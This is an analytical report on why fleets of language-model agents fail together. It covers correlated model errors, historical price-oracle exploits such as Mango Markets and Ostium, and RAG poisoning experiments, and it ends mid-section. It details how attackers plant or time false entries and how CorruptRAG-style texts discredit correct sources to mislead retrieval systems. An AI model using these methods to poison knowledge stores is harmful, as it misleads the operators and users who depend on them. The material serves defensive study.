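Applicants can be harmed when firms use language models that make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated firms that use language models to rank real résumés and interview the top quarter. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent.

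These results apply to agents that compete for something scarce, such as purchasing agents that all rank suppliers from one knowledge base, but not to agents that look up a version number, because one agent can use the right answer without taking it away from another. The older comparison with farming fits such lookups better. A field planted with one crop variety may produce more in a normal year, but a single disease can destroy all of it.

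### When an attacker chooses the entry and the moment

A 1% error rate, averaged over many entries and days, is a sensible guide to accidental errors, which occur regardless of how many agents will read an entry. But an attacker can pick the entry that the whole fleet is about to use, falsify it the night before a scheduled update and restore it the next day. The knowledge base's average error rate hardly changes, but every agent that looks up the entry during the update gets a false answer.

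Routine audits are also unlikely to catch such an entry. The database that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues poisoned held about 42 million entries, so an auditor who checked 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 4,200 chance of finding any particular false one. The audit would give a good estimate of the average error rate but almost no information about whether someone had attacked the database.

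When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the jury theorem implies that a majority vote does worse than one voter alone. If misleading evidence lowers each voter's chance of being right to 40%, a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. The encyclopedia's theorem for shared evidence allows for such cases, but it assumes that they are no more common than equally strong cases in which the evidence helps. That assumption is plausible when evidence misleads by accident, but an attacker creates misleading cases on purpose.

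Defenders therefore need to know the worst case. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures it as the smallest number of upstream faults that could reach enough voters to decide the outcome. If five agents vote on an action, three approvals are enough, and three of the agents read the same data feed, the count is one, because corrupting that feed could produce all three approvals. He and Yu proved that the count can stay at one no matter how many agents vote. Adding agents never raises it if the number of required approvals stays the same.

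The count's accuracy depends on how well the defender knows where the data comes from. If two services that looked like separate sources turn out to query the same database, the count drops from two to one. The count also includes every agent that a fault could reach. Some of those agents might notice the error, so an attacker may need more faults than the count suggests.

In a deliberate attack, the average error rate matters less than the damage that misled agents do and the factors in the earlier comparison of an attacker's gain and the resources needed, such as how hard it is to change a source and how quickly the attack is detected.

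### Shared sources and shared models

Agents can also fail together because they run on the same language model, or on models that make similar mistakes. This needs a different remedy than a shared source does. Five different models that read a false entry saying version 99.0.1 is current may all read it correctly and all be wrong. If five copies of one model each read a different, independent document, one false document misleads only one copy, but all five may still misread the same kind of sentence.

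In He and Yu's count, two of three votes are enough to approve an action. One false source can decide the vote if three different models all read it, but an attacker has to falsify two sources if three copies of one model read separate ones. The figure of two covers only faults in the evidence, since a flaw in the model could still mislead all three copies.

Both kinds of failure occurred in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), which gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same documents for each of 1,189 prediction-market questions and asked them to settle it. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten documents mentioned it, and all three models answered no. More documents might have corrected that answer. Another question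 was whether a US budget bill would become law and cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The documents implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models read them with the same caution and answered no because no document explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law.

Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote was right only 82.9% of the time. Letting the models read each other's reasoning before a final vote reduced accuracy to about 76%. Kota attributes this drop to confident but mistaken arguments persuading models that had been right.

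*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) separated the effects of source and model more carefully, using one small model and invented company memos about quarterly revenue. The model read a memo several times and estimated the revenue each time. A simple method then combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 independent memos, the range contained it 93% of the time, so the number of estimates alone wasn't the problem.

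The model also tended to repeat its own reading errors, which had a correlation of about 0.72 across repeated readings of one memo. An operator who knows that several reports share a source must therefore also account for the same model having written them all.

Comparing the wording of reports doesn't reliably show whether they share a source. Bara tested a program that grouped similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Rewording the explanations changed the program's count by an average of 1.4, while quadrupling the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04. The rewording was artificial, but an attacker could do the same by publishing one false claim in several styles. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a shared news feed, acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% under a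 majority vote and also when a judge who could see the original material reviewed the answers.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using several models would help most if they made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this with results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other 349 models on 12,032. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

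Later studies measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

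Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two answers was better. Their main panel was five small models with freely available weights, each used with two prompts. They also tested newer, stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were right 92% of the time on average. The strong models made fewer mistakes but shared more of them, making the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors were more correlated than those of human forecasters, which typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

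| Study | Models | Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven families | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, two prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 strong models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kota | 3, reading the same documents | Settling prediction markets | 0.60 | 1.4 |
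| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The effective numbers in the last two rows come from applying the formula above to the published correlations.

The correlation between models' errors depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although several other models in the study had correlations of around 0.90 with each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. An operator therefore can't assume that two models will err independently just because they did in someone else's test.

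Some of the overlap may also have causes other than similarity between the models. Kohli's correct answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also lists mistakes in the answer key as a possible cause of shared errors. Another cause is that some questions are hard for every model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested models on the cooperative card game Hanabi, shared difficulty explained most of the joint errors. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between actual and independent voting, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the questions people find hard may differ from those models find hard.

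Changing the model helps in some cases. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model made their failures overlap less, but choosing that model from another company brought no clear further benefit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a majority vote of three or four models from different families chose between answers better than models trained specifically to score them. The vote failed on questions where the models shared a misconception, even when it was unanimous.

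These correlations describe ordinary mistakes, so they don't predict what happens when someone poisons a store. A false entry can mislead even models that have no weaknesses in common. Measuring how often agents accept such entries requires experiments on deference.

### One well-kept store or several weaker ones

The best argument for a single store is that a company can concentrate its limited reviewers on it. With ten competent reviewers, the company can have all ten watch one store or assign two to each of five stores, and the second arrangement may leave errors in all five that a larger team would have caught. Adding weaker sources can also make a vote worse. According to the encyclopedia, new voters who are less competent than the existing voters may lower the majority's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues saw this when they combined the six strong models they tested with the five small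 ones. The effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies on their own.

Separate stores may not be independent either. Suppose each agent consults three sources that are each wrong 5% of the time and accepts the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. If the sources are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, which beats a single store that is wrong 1% of the time. But in the simple model where sources share an outcome with probability r, the majority is wrong with probability

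0.05r + 0.00725(1 − r)

This exceeds 1% once r is above about 0.06, or about 0.18 with five sources instead of three. If the sources copy from the same registry or employ the same contractor, r could easily exceed either threshold. The operator would then be paying for several stores and getting worse answers than one store would give.

The best argument for several stores is that a single store gives no warning when it is wrong. If a false entry is the only entry, every agent gets the same answer and nothing looks unusual. Independent sources sometimes disagree, showing the operator where to look. Disagreement was a useful signal even among Kota's correlated models, whose majority answer was right 88% of the time when they were unanimous and 58% when they split. Several stores can also limit the damage from an attack nobody foresaw, while better review of one store mostly stops attacks its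 reviewers know about.

If an operator divides a hundred agents equally among ten stores, one false entry misleads at most ten agents. However, an attacker who needs to mislead only a few agents can choose the weakest of the ten stores. If each agent instead waits for two sources to agree, which doubled the attacker's cost in the earlier example, an attacker who changes only one source can still stop the agents from working. A stoppage is usually easier to notice and repair than a false answer the agents have acted on.

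An operator can get this protection and still keep the more accurate store. Suppose the store is wrong in 1% of lookups, an independent source is wrong in 5%, and an agent stops whenever the two disagree. Both are wrong in at most 0.05% of lookups, but they disagree in about 6%, and someone has to investigate each disagreement. A fleet that makes 10,000 lookups a day would be interrupted about 590 times a day, which is too often for routine facts. The check may be reasonable if agents make it only before actions that are hard to undo, such as installing a package or sending a payment.

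## What happened when price oracles were manipulated

Attackers have exploited price oracles in four main ways. Some moved the real market price that the oracle reads. Others forged the report that carries the price to the blockchain, or exploited a flaw in the software that checks the report. Where people vote on the answer, an attacker can also try to control the vote. A defense against one of these attacks may not work against the others. Each attack has a counterpart in a shared knowledge base.

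### Mango Markets: a real price that one trader had moved

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. Users deposited tokens and could borrow other users' deposits against the value of their own holdings, which the platform worked out from an oracle's prices. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg emptied much of it in five steps:

1. He put about 5 million USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar, into each of two accounts.
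2. One account sold the other a very large bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. The bet was a perpetual, a contract with no expiry date. The buyer gains when the price rises, and the seller loses the same amount.
3. He bought MNGO on the three exchanges that the oracle read. Few people traded the token, so his purchases multiplied its price within minutes.
4. The oracle reported the new price, and the buying account now showed an enormous profit. He borrowed other users' deposits against it.
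5. He then traded in the opposite direction. In roughly half an hour he had withdrawn over $100 million.

The money came from the platform's other depositors, as a rounded example shows. Suppose the bet covers 400 million tokens at 4 cents each, and the price rises to 50 cents. The buying account gains $184 million and the selling account loses the same amount, so together they have gained nothing. But the selling account holds only $5 million, and the platform cannot collect the rest of the loss. It can still lend against the buying account's whole gain. The borrower takes the loans and abandons both accounts, leaving the other depositors with the loss.

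The oracle worked as intended. MNGO really was trading at the reported price, because Eisenberg was paying it. The platform's mistake was to value hundreds of millions of tokens at the price of the last few sold. Nobody would have paid 50 cents each for that many, and the price fell back once he stopped buying.

Taking the median would not have helped, because Eisenberg moved the price on all three exchanges. More nodes would not have helped either, because they would have read the same exchanges.

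Reading prices from more exchanges would have made the attack more expensive, but it would not have supplied independent sources. If MNGO costs 50 cents on one exchange and 4 cents on another, traders buy it on the cheaper exchange and sell it on the other until the prices meet. The manipulator has to keep buying to hold the price up against their sales. But the same trading also raises the price on the other exchanges, so ten exchanges can all report a price driven up by one person's purchases.

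Averaging the price over time would have helped more. If a price rises tenfold for 20 minutes, a one-hour average reaches four times the true price, which is still ruinous for a lender. A one-day average rises by only 12.5%, but it would also lag hours behind a real collapse.

An oracle can also publish no price when its sources disagree. CF Benchmarks, a company that calculates reference prices for digital currencies, has such a rule. Its notice *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 the prices of a token called TrueFi diverged so far between exchanges that every exchange breached the company's limit for suspect data. The company excluded them all and published nothing. The notice gives no reason for the divergence, which may have been innocent. Such a rule could stop an attacker who moves the price on one exchange out of three, but it is weaker against someone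 who moves the price on all three together, as Eisenberg did.

### Two more thin markets

A lender can also limit how much of a thinly traded token it accepts. Venus, a lending platform on the BNB Chain blockchain, capped THE, the token of the exchange Thena, at 14.5 million tokens. On 15 March 2026 an attacker got 53.2 million counted as collateral, 3.67 times the limit, and borrowed about $14.9 million in other currencies against the inflated position. According to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, posted on the project's own forum, the attacker exploited both the thin market and a gap in Venus's accounting. The software applied the limit to ordinary deposits but not to tokens sent directly to the contract as a "donation", which still counted as collateral.

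Venus recovered most of the money by selling the attacker's position, and was left with a little over $2 million in loans not covered by collateral. The limit was sensible, but it applied to only one of the two ways tokens could arrive. A knowledge store has the same weakness if editors review every submitted entry while an import job adds others without review.

Blend, the largest lending marketplace on the Stellar blockchain, lost about $10.8 million in one of its independently run markets. Bankless' *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit* describes how the attacker raised the price of a token called USTRY from $1.05 to more than $100 in a single transaction. At $100, the same holding supports a loan about 95 times as large. USTRY is a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value, so a person who saw it priced at $100 would have known something was wrong. The lending contract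 would have needed a rule, written in advance, to reject such prices. That rule is easy to write for a token that should stay near a dollar, but much harder for one like MNGO, whose price might double in a week without any manipulation.

An agent may be better than a contract at spotting suspicious values, because a language model can flag a jump from version 4.2 to 99.0.1 as odd even if no programmer foresaw it. But an attacker can choose version 4.3 instead, which would look like an ordinary update.

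The counterpart in a knowledge store is a true entry about something an attacker has arranged, such as a malicious release by a library's real maintainer. A closer match to Mango Markets would be a store that records how often developers download each library, so that agents can recommend popular ones. An attacker who wants agents to recommend a bad library could write a program that downloads it a million times. The registry would count the downloads correctly, the import job would copy the count correctly, and the entry's provenance would be accurate. The operator could instead use a measure that is harder to inflate, such as the number of established projects that depend on the library, though an attacker with enough time could inflate that too.

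### United States v. Eisenberg

Eisenberg publicly defended the trade as legal and returned part of the money under an agreement with the platform's members. The Justice Department charged him in January 2023. In 2024, after a ten-day trial in New York, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The department said this was its first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency.

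In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He overturned two of them because the government had brought the case in the wrong district. Prosecutors must show that an essential part of a crime happened in the district where they hold the trial, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that the government offered. AscendEX, one of the exchanges Eisenberg used to move the price, had hired a firm whose staff in Manhattan helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO while the price was false. The judge found neither link sufficient. He vacated these two convictions without acquitting Eisenberg, so the government could prosecute him on the same charges again. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated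 in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to do so.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because it requires a deception and there was no evidence that he had told the platform anything untrue. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the reasoning at length. The platform had no terms of service, and no evidence showed that it required a promise to repay. In the judge's view, the word "borrow" on a button did not create one. The government argued that by pressing the button Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral's value itself.

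WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) groups the ruling with two other recent decisions in which prosecutors faced the same difficulty. Someone who manipulates a market only by trading makes no statement that could be false, so prosecutors have tried to treat the trades themselves as implied misstatements, or to argue that the trader owed the other side a duty of confidence.

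The government appealed, arguing in a brief of 22 December 2025 that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that the judge had ignored the platform's user guide. According to DL News, the brief says the guide told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a measure of their account's health above zero until they had repaid the loan. It also compares the platform's software to the programs that banks use to approve loans, which people can deceive in the legal sense even though no human reads the application. People also controlled Mango Markets, since they could change or pause it and did so after the theft. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by the start of December 2026.

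The government's argument about the guide looks stronger than its argument about the button, because a written condition is better evidence of what a borrower agreed to. Whichever side wins, the operator of a knowledge store could require contributors to accept written terms under which they vouch for what they submit, so that anyone who plants a false entry breaks an explicit promise. The judge's reasoning would be harder to apply to most poisoned entries. An entry that gives the current version as 99.0.1 is a false statement, whereas Eisenberg's trades really happened. Someone who inflates a download count is in a position more like Eisenberg's.

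Even a clear law would help only against people whom the authorities can find. Most attackers do not announce themselves.

### Ostium: a forged report with a valid signature

In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million from Ostium, a platform for betting on the prices of currencies, shares and metals, by supplying it with a false bitcoin price. Bitcoin trades around the clock on dozens of exchanges, so the real price was easy to look up, but Ostium's contract used only the price report it received.

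DeFiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* explains how the Ostium platform gets its prices. Gold and Apple shares do not trade on a blockchain, so a contract cannot read their prices from a market there. Instead, Ostium delivers a signed price report to the contract when a trade needs one, such as when a customer opens or closes a position. One supplier provides prices for assets such as gold and shares, Chainlink provides them for digital currencies, and automated services carry the reports to the contract. This avoids the cost of publishing every price continuously, but it also makes each trade depend on two particular reports, one at the start and one at the end.

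The attacker gained access to the systems behind these price reports and submitted false bitcoin prices. According to QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026), the forged reports had valid signatures, so the contract accepted them. The attacker then opened and closed trades at prices they chose. Halborn, another security firm, says the attacker bought at an artificially low price and sold at the market price. The profits came from the OLP vault, a shared pool of money that pays traders when they win.

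The attacker needed almost no money of their own because Ostium let customers place bets much larger than their deposits. Suppose bitcoin trades at $100,000 and a forged report puts it at $90,000. A trader with $1,000 who can bet 50 times that amount opens a $50,000 position at the false price, closes it at the true one, which is 11% higher, and gains about $5,600. If the trader stakes the full balance each time and nothing limits the size of the bets, six such trades turn $1,000 into more than the vault lost.

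Ostium, quoted in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit*, says the breach occurred outside the blockchain and that it found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts or in the shared keys that control them. Halborn attributes the theft to a stolen private key and adds that Ostium had deliberately excluded the attacked systems from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Outside researchers therefore had little reason to examine them.

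The theft also shows the limits of protocols that combine many nodes' observations. An attacker who can sign reports after the nodes have agreed on a price does not have to mislead any of them. The contract might have stopped the attack by requiring signatures from several keys held in separate places, or by comparing each report with a bitcoin price from a second supplier. That comparison would have been easy for bitcoin but harder for some of the platform's other assets.

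In a knowledge store, the attacker would steal the credentials of an editor or an import job. The store would attribute the false entry to a trusted account, and an agent that checked its provenance would find nothing wrong. A signature proves that someone used the right key, which is good evidence of who wrote the entry only while the author alone has that key. Repair may also be difficult, because every entry signed since the theft is suspect, including the true ones, and the curator has to work out when the theft happened.

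### Bonzo Lend: a faulty check

Five days before the Ostium theft, an attacker submitted a hugely inflated price for a token named SAUCE and borrowed about $9.05 million against it from Bonzo Lend, a lending platform on the Hedera network. SAUCE kept its usual price on the market, and nobody had stolen a key. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million*, which draws on the platform's preliminary report, traces the loss to a flaw in a verifier supplied by Supra, the company that ran the oracle.

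A verifier is the program that checks the signature on a price report before any other contract may use the price. Supra's verifier used BLS signatures, which combine the approvals of many signers into one short signature. Checking one signature instead of dozens takes less computation, but a single mistake in the verifier lets an attacker bypass all the signers at once. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) classes the attack as a bypass of this check, which would have worked no matter how many honest nodes the oracle had.

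A second wallet borrowed about $1 million more, but its owner claimed to be a friendly hacker and promised to return the money. Supra repaired the verifier. According to QuillAudits, Hedera said that Bonzo Lend's own contracts had worked as designed. This is accurate, but the design let one company's verifier set the value of the collateral. QuillAudits recommends that the platform use a second oracle for every token it accepts and compare the two prices before using either. Even a crude comparison would have caught this attack, because the false price was so far from the real one.

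Faults of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Stake DAO, which runs a marketplace where others pay token holders for their votes, reported in its *Votemarket Incident Disclosure* (2026) that its oracle did not properly check the messages it received. The flaw had been there for about 17 months before someone exploited it. During that time, anyone who judged the system by its record would have thought it reliable.

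It is not always clear whether a forgery resembles the Ostium case or the Bonzo Lend case. Hydration, a trading platform, lost about $2.23 million to a forged update. The right fix depends on how the forger got the update accepted. If the forger had a genuine key, the operator must replace it and store the new one more safely, but if the check accepted an invalid signature, a new key would not prevent another forgery.

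Suppose a knowledge store is supposed to accept only entries signed by the package registry, but its checking program also passes entries with an empty signature field. The registry is trustworthy and its key is safe, yet anyone who can submit an entry can have it marked as verified. This could be worse than having no check, because a developer who sees the mark may decide that agents can skip other precautions. The operator can easily test for the fault by regularly submitting entries that the check should reject, since valid entries would never reveal it.

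### The disputed vote on Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. People had bet about $7 million on it. Late that month UMA's token holders voted to settle the market as yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the question, but it refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned. This was right in a narrow sense, because the votes were genuine, the software counted them correctly, and the contract paid the side that won.

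Many users blamed a single large holder who reportedly cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Others disputed that it was an attack and thought the large holders had voted as they expected the majority to vote. The arithmetic fits either account. A holder with 25% of the votes still needs a third of the remaining votes for a majority, so many other people must have voted yes too. They may have believed yes was the right answer, since officials had been talking about an agreement for weeks and the question's wording left some room for argument. But UMA rewards voters who side with the majority, so a voter who expects a big holder to choose yes has a reason to do the same.

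The vote records don't show which explanation is correct, because bribed, careless and sincere votes look identical on the blockchain. The main difference from the other cases is that when the problem is with the voters who act as judges, people also disagree about whether anything went wrong. In those cases, everyone agrees that bitcoin's price on Ostium was false and that the signature on the SAUCE price should have failed.

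Polymarket's later option of limiting a request to approved proposers may reduce the number of bad first answers, but it does not change who votes once a question reaches the token holders.

The judges of a knowledge store may be maintainers who approve submissions, or agents that confirm each other's entries, as in Mozilla.ai's cq. If every confirmation counts equally, a company with 500 agents has 500 votes, and an attacker can get as many by creating accounts. Limiting the weight of each account helps little when one person can open several, as the three accounts in the UMA vote suggest. The operator could instead count confirmations by organisation rather than by account, if it can verify which organisation is behind each one. An attacker also has a better chance of getting a false answer accepted if the question is loosely worded, such as whether a library is "still maintained", because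 honest reviewers may disagree about it.

### Which protections would have worked

The table compares three common protections in the cases where a price was wrong or misleading.

| What the attacker controlled | More nodes reading the same sources | A second price from another supplier | A one-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market (Mango Markets) | No help | Little help, since both suppliers would read the same market | Strong protection against a short attack |
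| The signed report (Ostium) | Helps only if the contract needs signatures from several separate keys | Would probably have stopped it | Weak if the attacker can forge the average |
| The check on the report (Bonzo Lend) | No help | Would probably have stopped it | Weak if the attacker can forge the average |

Adding nodes is the most familiar remedy, but it helps least. It guards against dishonest or broken nodes, and dishonest nodes were not the problem in any of these three cases. A second supplier is the best protection against forgery, since the attacker would have to break into two systems, but it does little against someone who has moved the market itself.

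For public software, comparing entries with the registry would catch both forged entries and those that slipped through a faulty check. Where no second source exists, as with a company's private notes, the operator depends on keeping the write paths secure, which Ostium failed to do.

### What case reports leave out

Reports like these are good evidence that an attack is possible and of how it worked. They are unusually reliable about payments and losses, because anyone can trace and total these on the blockchain. But a break-in to a company's private systems leaves no public trace, so outsiders depend largely on Ostium's word for how the intruder got into its systems.

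Most of the people who write the reports have something to gain or lose. A platform would rather blame its supplier than its own design, and a security firm sells the audits it recommends. First accounts can also be misleading. According to QuillAudits, Bonzo Lend cited volatile markets when it stopped lending on 11 July, and gave the real cause only hours later. Halborn's article on Ostium gives a loss of $18 million, an early estimate that was nearly $6 million too low.

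The reports don't show how common such attacks are. BlockSec counted three notable incidents in the week of 6 to 12 July 2026, with total losses of about $36.29 million. Bonzo Lend accounted for a quarter of that. The others were a misconfigured investment vault, which lost about $6 million, and a governance failure that cost about $21 million. The Ostium theft came three days after the week ended. Bonzo Lend and Ostium were both robbed through false prices within five days, but calculating a rate would also require knowing, for example, how many platforms used oracles that month without losing anything.

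Failed attacks are mostly missing as well, so a list of thefts can't show how often defences work. Ten reported thefts could come from 12 attempts, in which case the defences hardly work, or from 1,000, in which case they stop 99% of attacks. The list also can't show which protections work best, because a platform whose second price feed blocked a forged report has no loss to disclose.

Whether oracle manipulation is declining depends heavily on what counts as manipulation. Much of the research deals with flash loans, which let someone borrow a very large sum without collateral as long as they repay it within the same transaction. An attacker can use a flash loan to move a price briefly, and averaging the price over several blocks is a good defence against that. But Eisenberg used his own deposits over half an hour, and QuillAudits states that the Ostium theft involved no flash loan, so losses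 from false prices could rise even if flash loan attacks became rarer.

The totals shift in the same way. Among the Venus, Bonzo Lend and Ostium cases, all from 2026, a definition limited to moving a market price covers only Venus, with about $2 million in unpaid loans, while including forged reports and faulty checks raises the total to about $35 million. BlockSec commented that in the July week it reviewed, security failed more in the surrounding infrastructure and operations than in the platforms' core code. That would fit a shift from moving markets towards breaking into the systems around them, the kind of attack to which a knowledge store is most exposed, but three incidents in one week are far too few to establish such a trend.

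Any rate taken from price oracles should also be applied to knowledge stores with caution. An attacker who plants a false price makes money within minutes, and that money is easy to move. The Bonzo Lend attacker sent the proceeds through several networks and into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. A false version number earns the attacker nothing until an agent installs the package and the attacker finds a use for the access, so fewer thieves may try it. But a drained vault is impossible to overlook, while a company whose agents acted on a false entry may never find out, and there is no public ledger where anyone else could see it. The small number of known attacks on shared stores is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

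## Experiments that plant false documents in a searchable collection

Lists of real attacks leave out most failed attempts, but researchers who plant false documents themselves can count every failure. They usually choose a set of questions, pick a wrong answer to each, and add documents supporting the wrong answers to a large collection. Then they ask a RAG system the questions and measure the attack success rate.

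### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The search has to return it for the question, and the model then has to answer from it rather than from the other documents it reads. The chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

The two conditions can conflict. A search will almost always return a copy of the question, because no text is more similar to it, but the copy contains no answer. A persuasive false article may not resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it.

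Zou and colleagues began each false text with the exact question, followed by a short passage, written by the language model GPT-4, that supported the wrong answer. For a question about who runs OpenAI, the passage described Tim Cook moving there from Apple. They tested each passage by giving it to a model as its only source, and rewrote it if the model didn't give the intended answer. This took about two attempts on average. The attacker didn't need access to the search software or to the model that would answer the question.

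Each part did much worse alone. The main test used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that comes with 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. When the planted texts were only copies of the question, the search returned all of them, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they were only false passages, the search returned about half of them and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. With both parts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

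### From five planted texts to one

The 97% figure comes from a test that favored the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, and the system read the five texts closest to the question. On average, 96% of what it read came from the attacker. A RAG system is working as intended when it repeats the only answer in its sources, so the test provides little information about how a model handles conflicting evidence.

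The attack still worked when the system read more texts, but less often. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the success rate fell from 99% when the system read five texts to 41% when it read 50, at least 45 of which were genuine.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. They also checked 50 questions without an attack. For most of them, fewer than three of the top five retrieved texts supported the right answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber those. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on which of four GPT models answered.

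The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one text per question, but the text discredits the other sources as well as contradicting them. It repeats the question, describes the correct answer as a mistake found in outdated sources, and presents the wrong answer as the latest finding. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. One version fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result as fluent prose. On Natural Questions, the template version succeeded 89% to 97% of the time and the fluent version 85% to 95%.

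The two attacks differed most when Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts for each question and let the system read ten texts. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while the fluent version of CorruptRAG fell only from 95% to 81%. Extra correct documents can counteract an ordinary false claim, but they help much less against a text that includes a reason to disregard them. Removing "outdated" or "latest" from the template left CorruptRAG's success rate above 90%, so the attack doesn't depend on either word alone.

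### One planted document against four system designs

These attacks mostly targeted systems that search once and then answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested whether other designs resist them better. The experiment used the same 2.68 million passages and ran every design on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Korn kept only questions for which the search already found a passage with the right answer, and dropped those whose planted answer could also count as correct. That left 921 questions, each with one false document planted against it.

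- **Plain RAG** fetches ten passages, and the model answers in a single step.
- **The searching agent** chooses its own searches. It can reword them, open individual documents and stop when it has enough evidence.
- **The debate system**, a version of a published design called MADAM-RAG, gives each of ten passages to a separate agent. The agents answer, read each other's answers and revise their own. A last model call, the aggregator, then writes the final answer.
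- **The recursive system** collects every passage from each Wikipedia article that appears in the first hundred search results, typically about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to filter and compare them, and calls itself to read selected parts.

Korn ran each design first without an attack, then with a plain contradiction, which was an encyclopedia-like passage that stated a wrong answer as fact. The third run used a text in CorruptRAG's fluent style that promoted the same wrong answer. The success rates in the table cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the false document.

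| Design | Correct without an attack | Success of a plain contradiction | Success of a discrediting text | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6 seconds |
| Searching agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11 seconds |
| Debate system | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 337 seconds |
| Recursive system | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 80 seconds |

Plain RAG, the searching agent and the recursive system were almost equally accurate without an attack, so an operator who compared them only on ordinary questions would not have learned how differently they respond to an attack.

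### Why discrediting the other sources works

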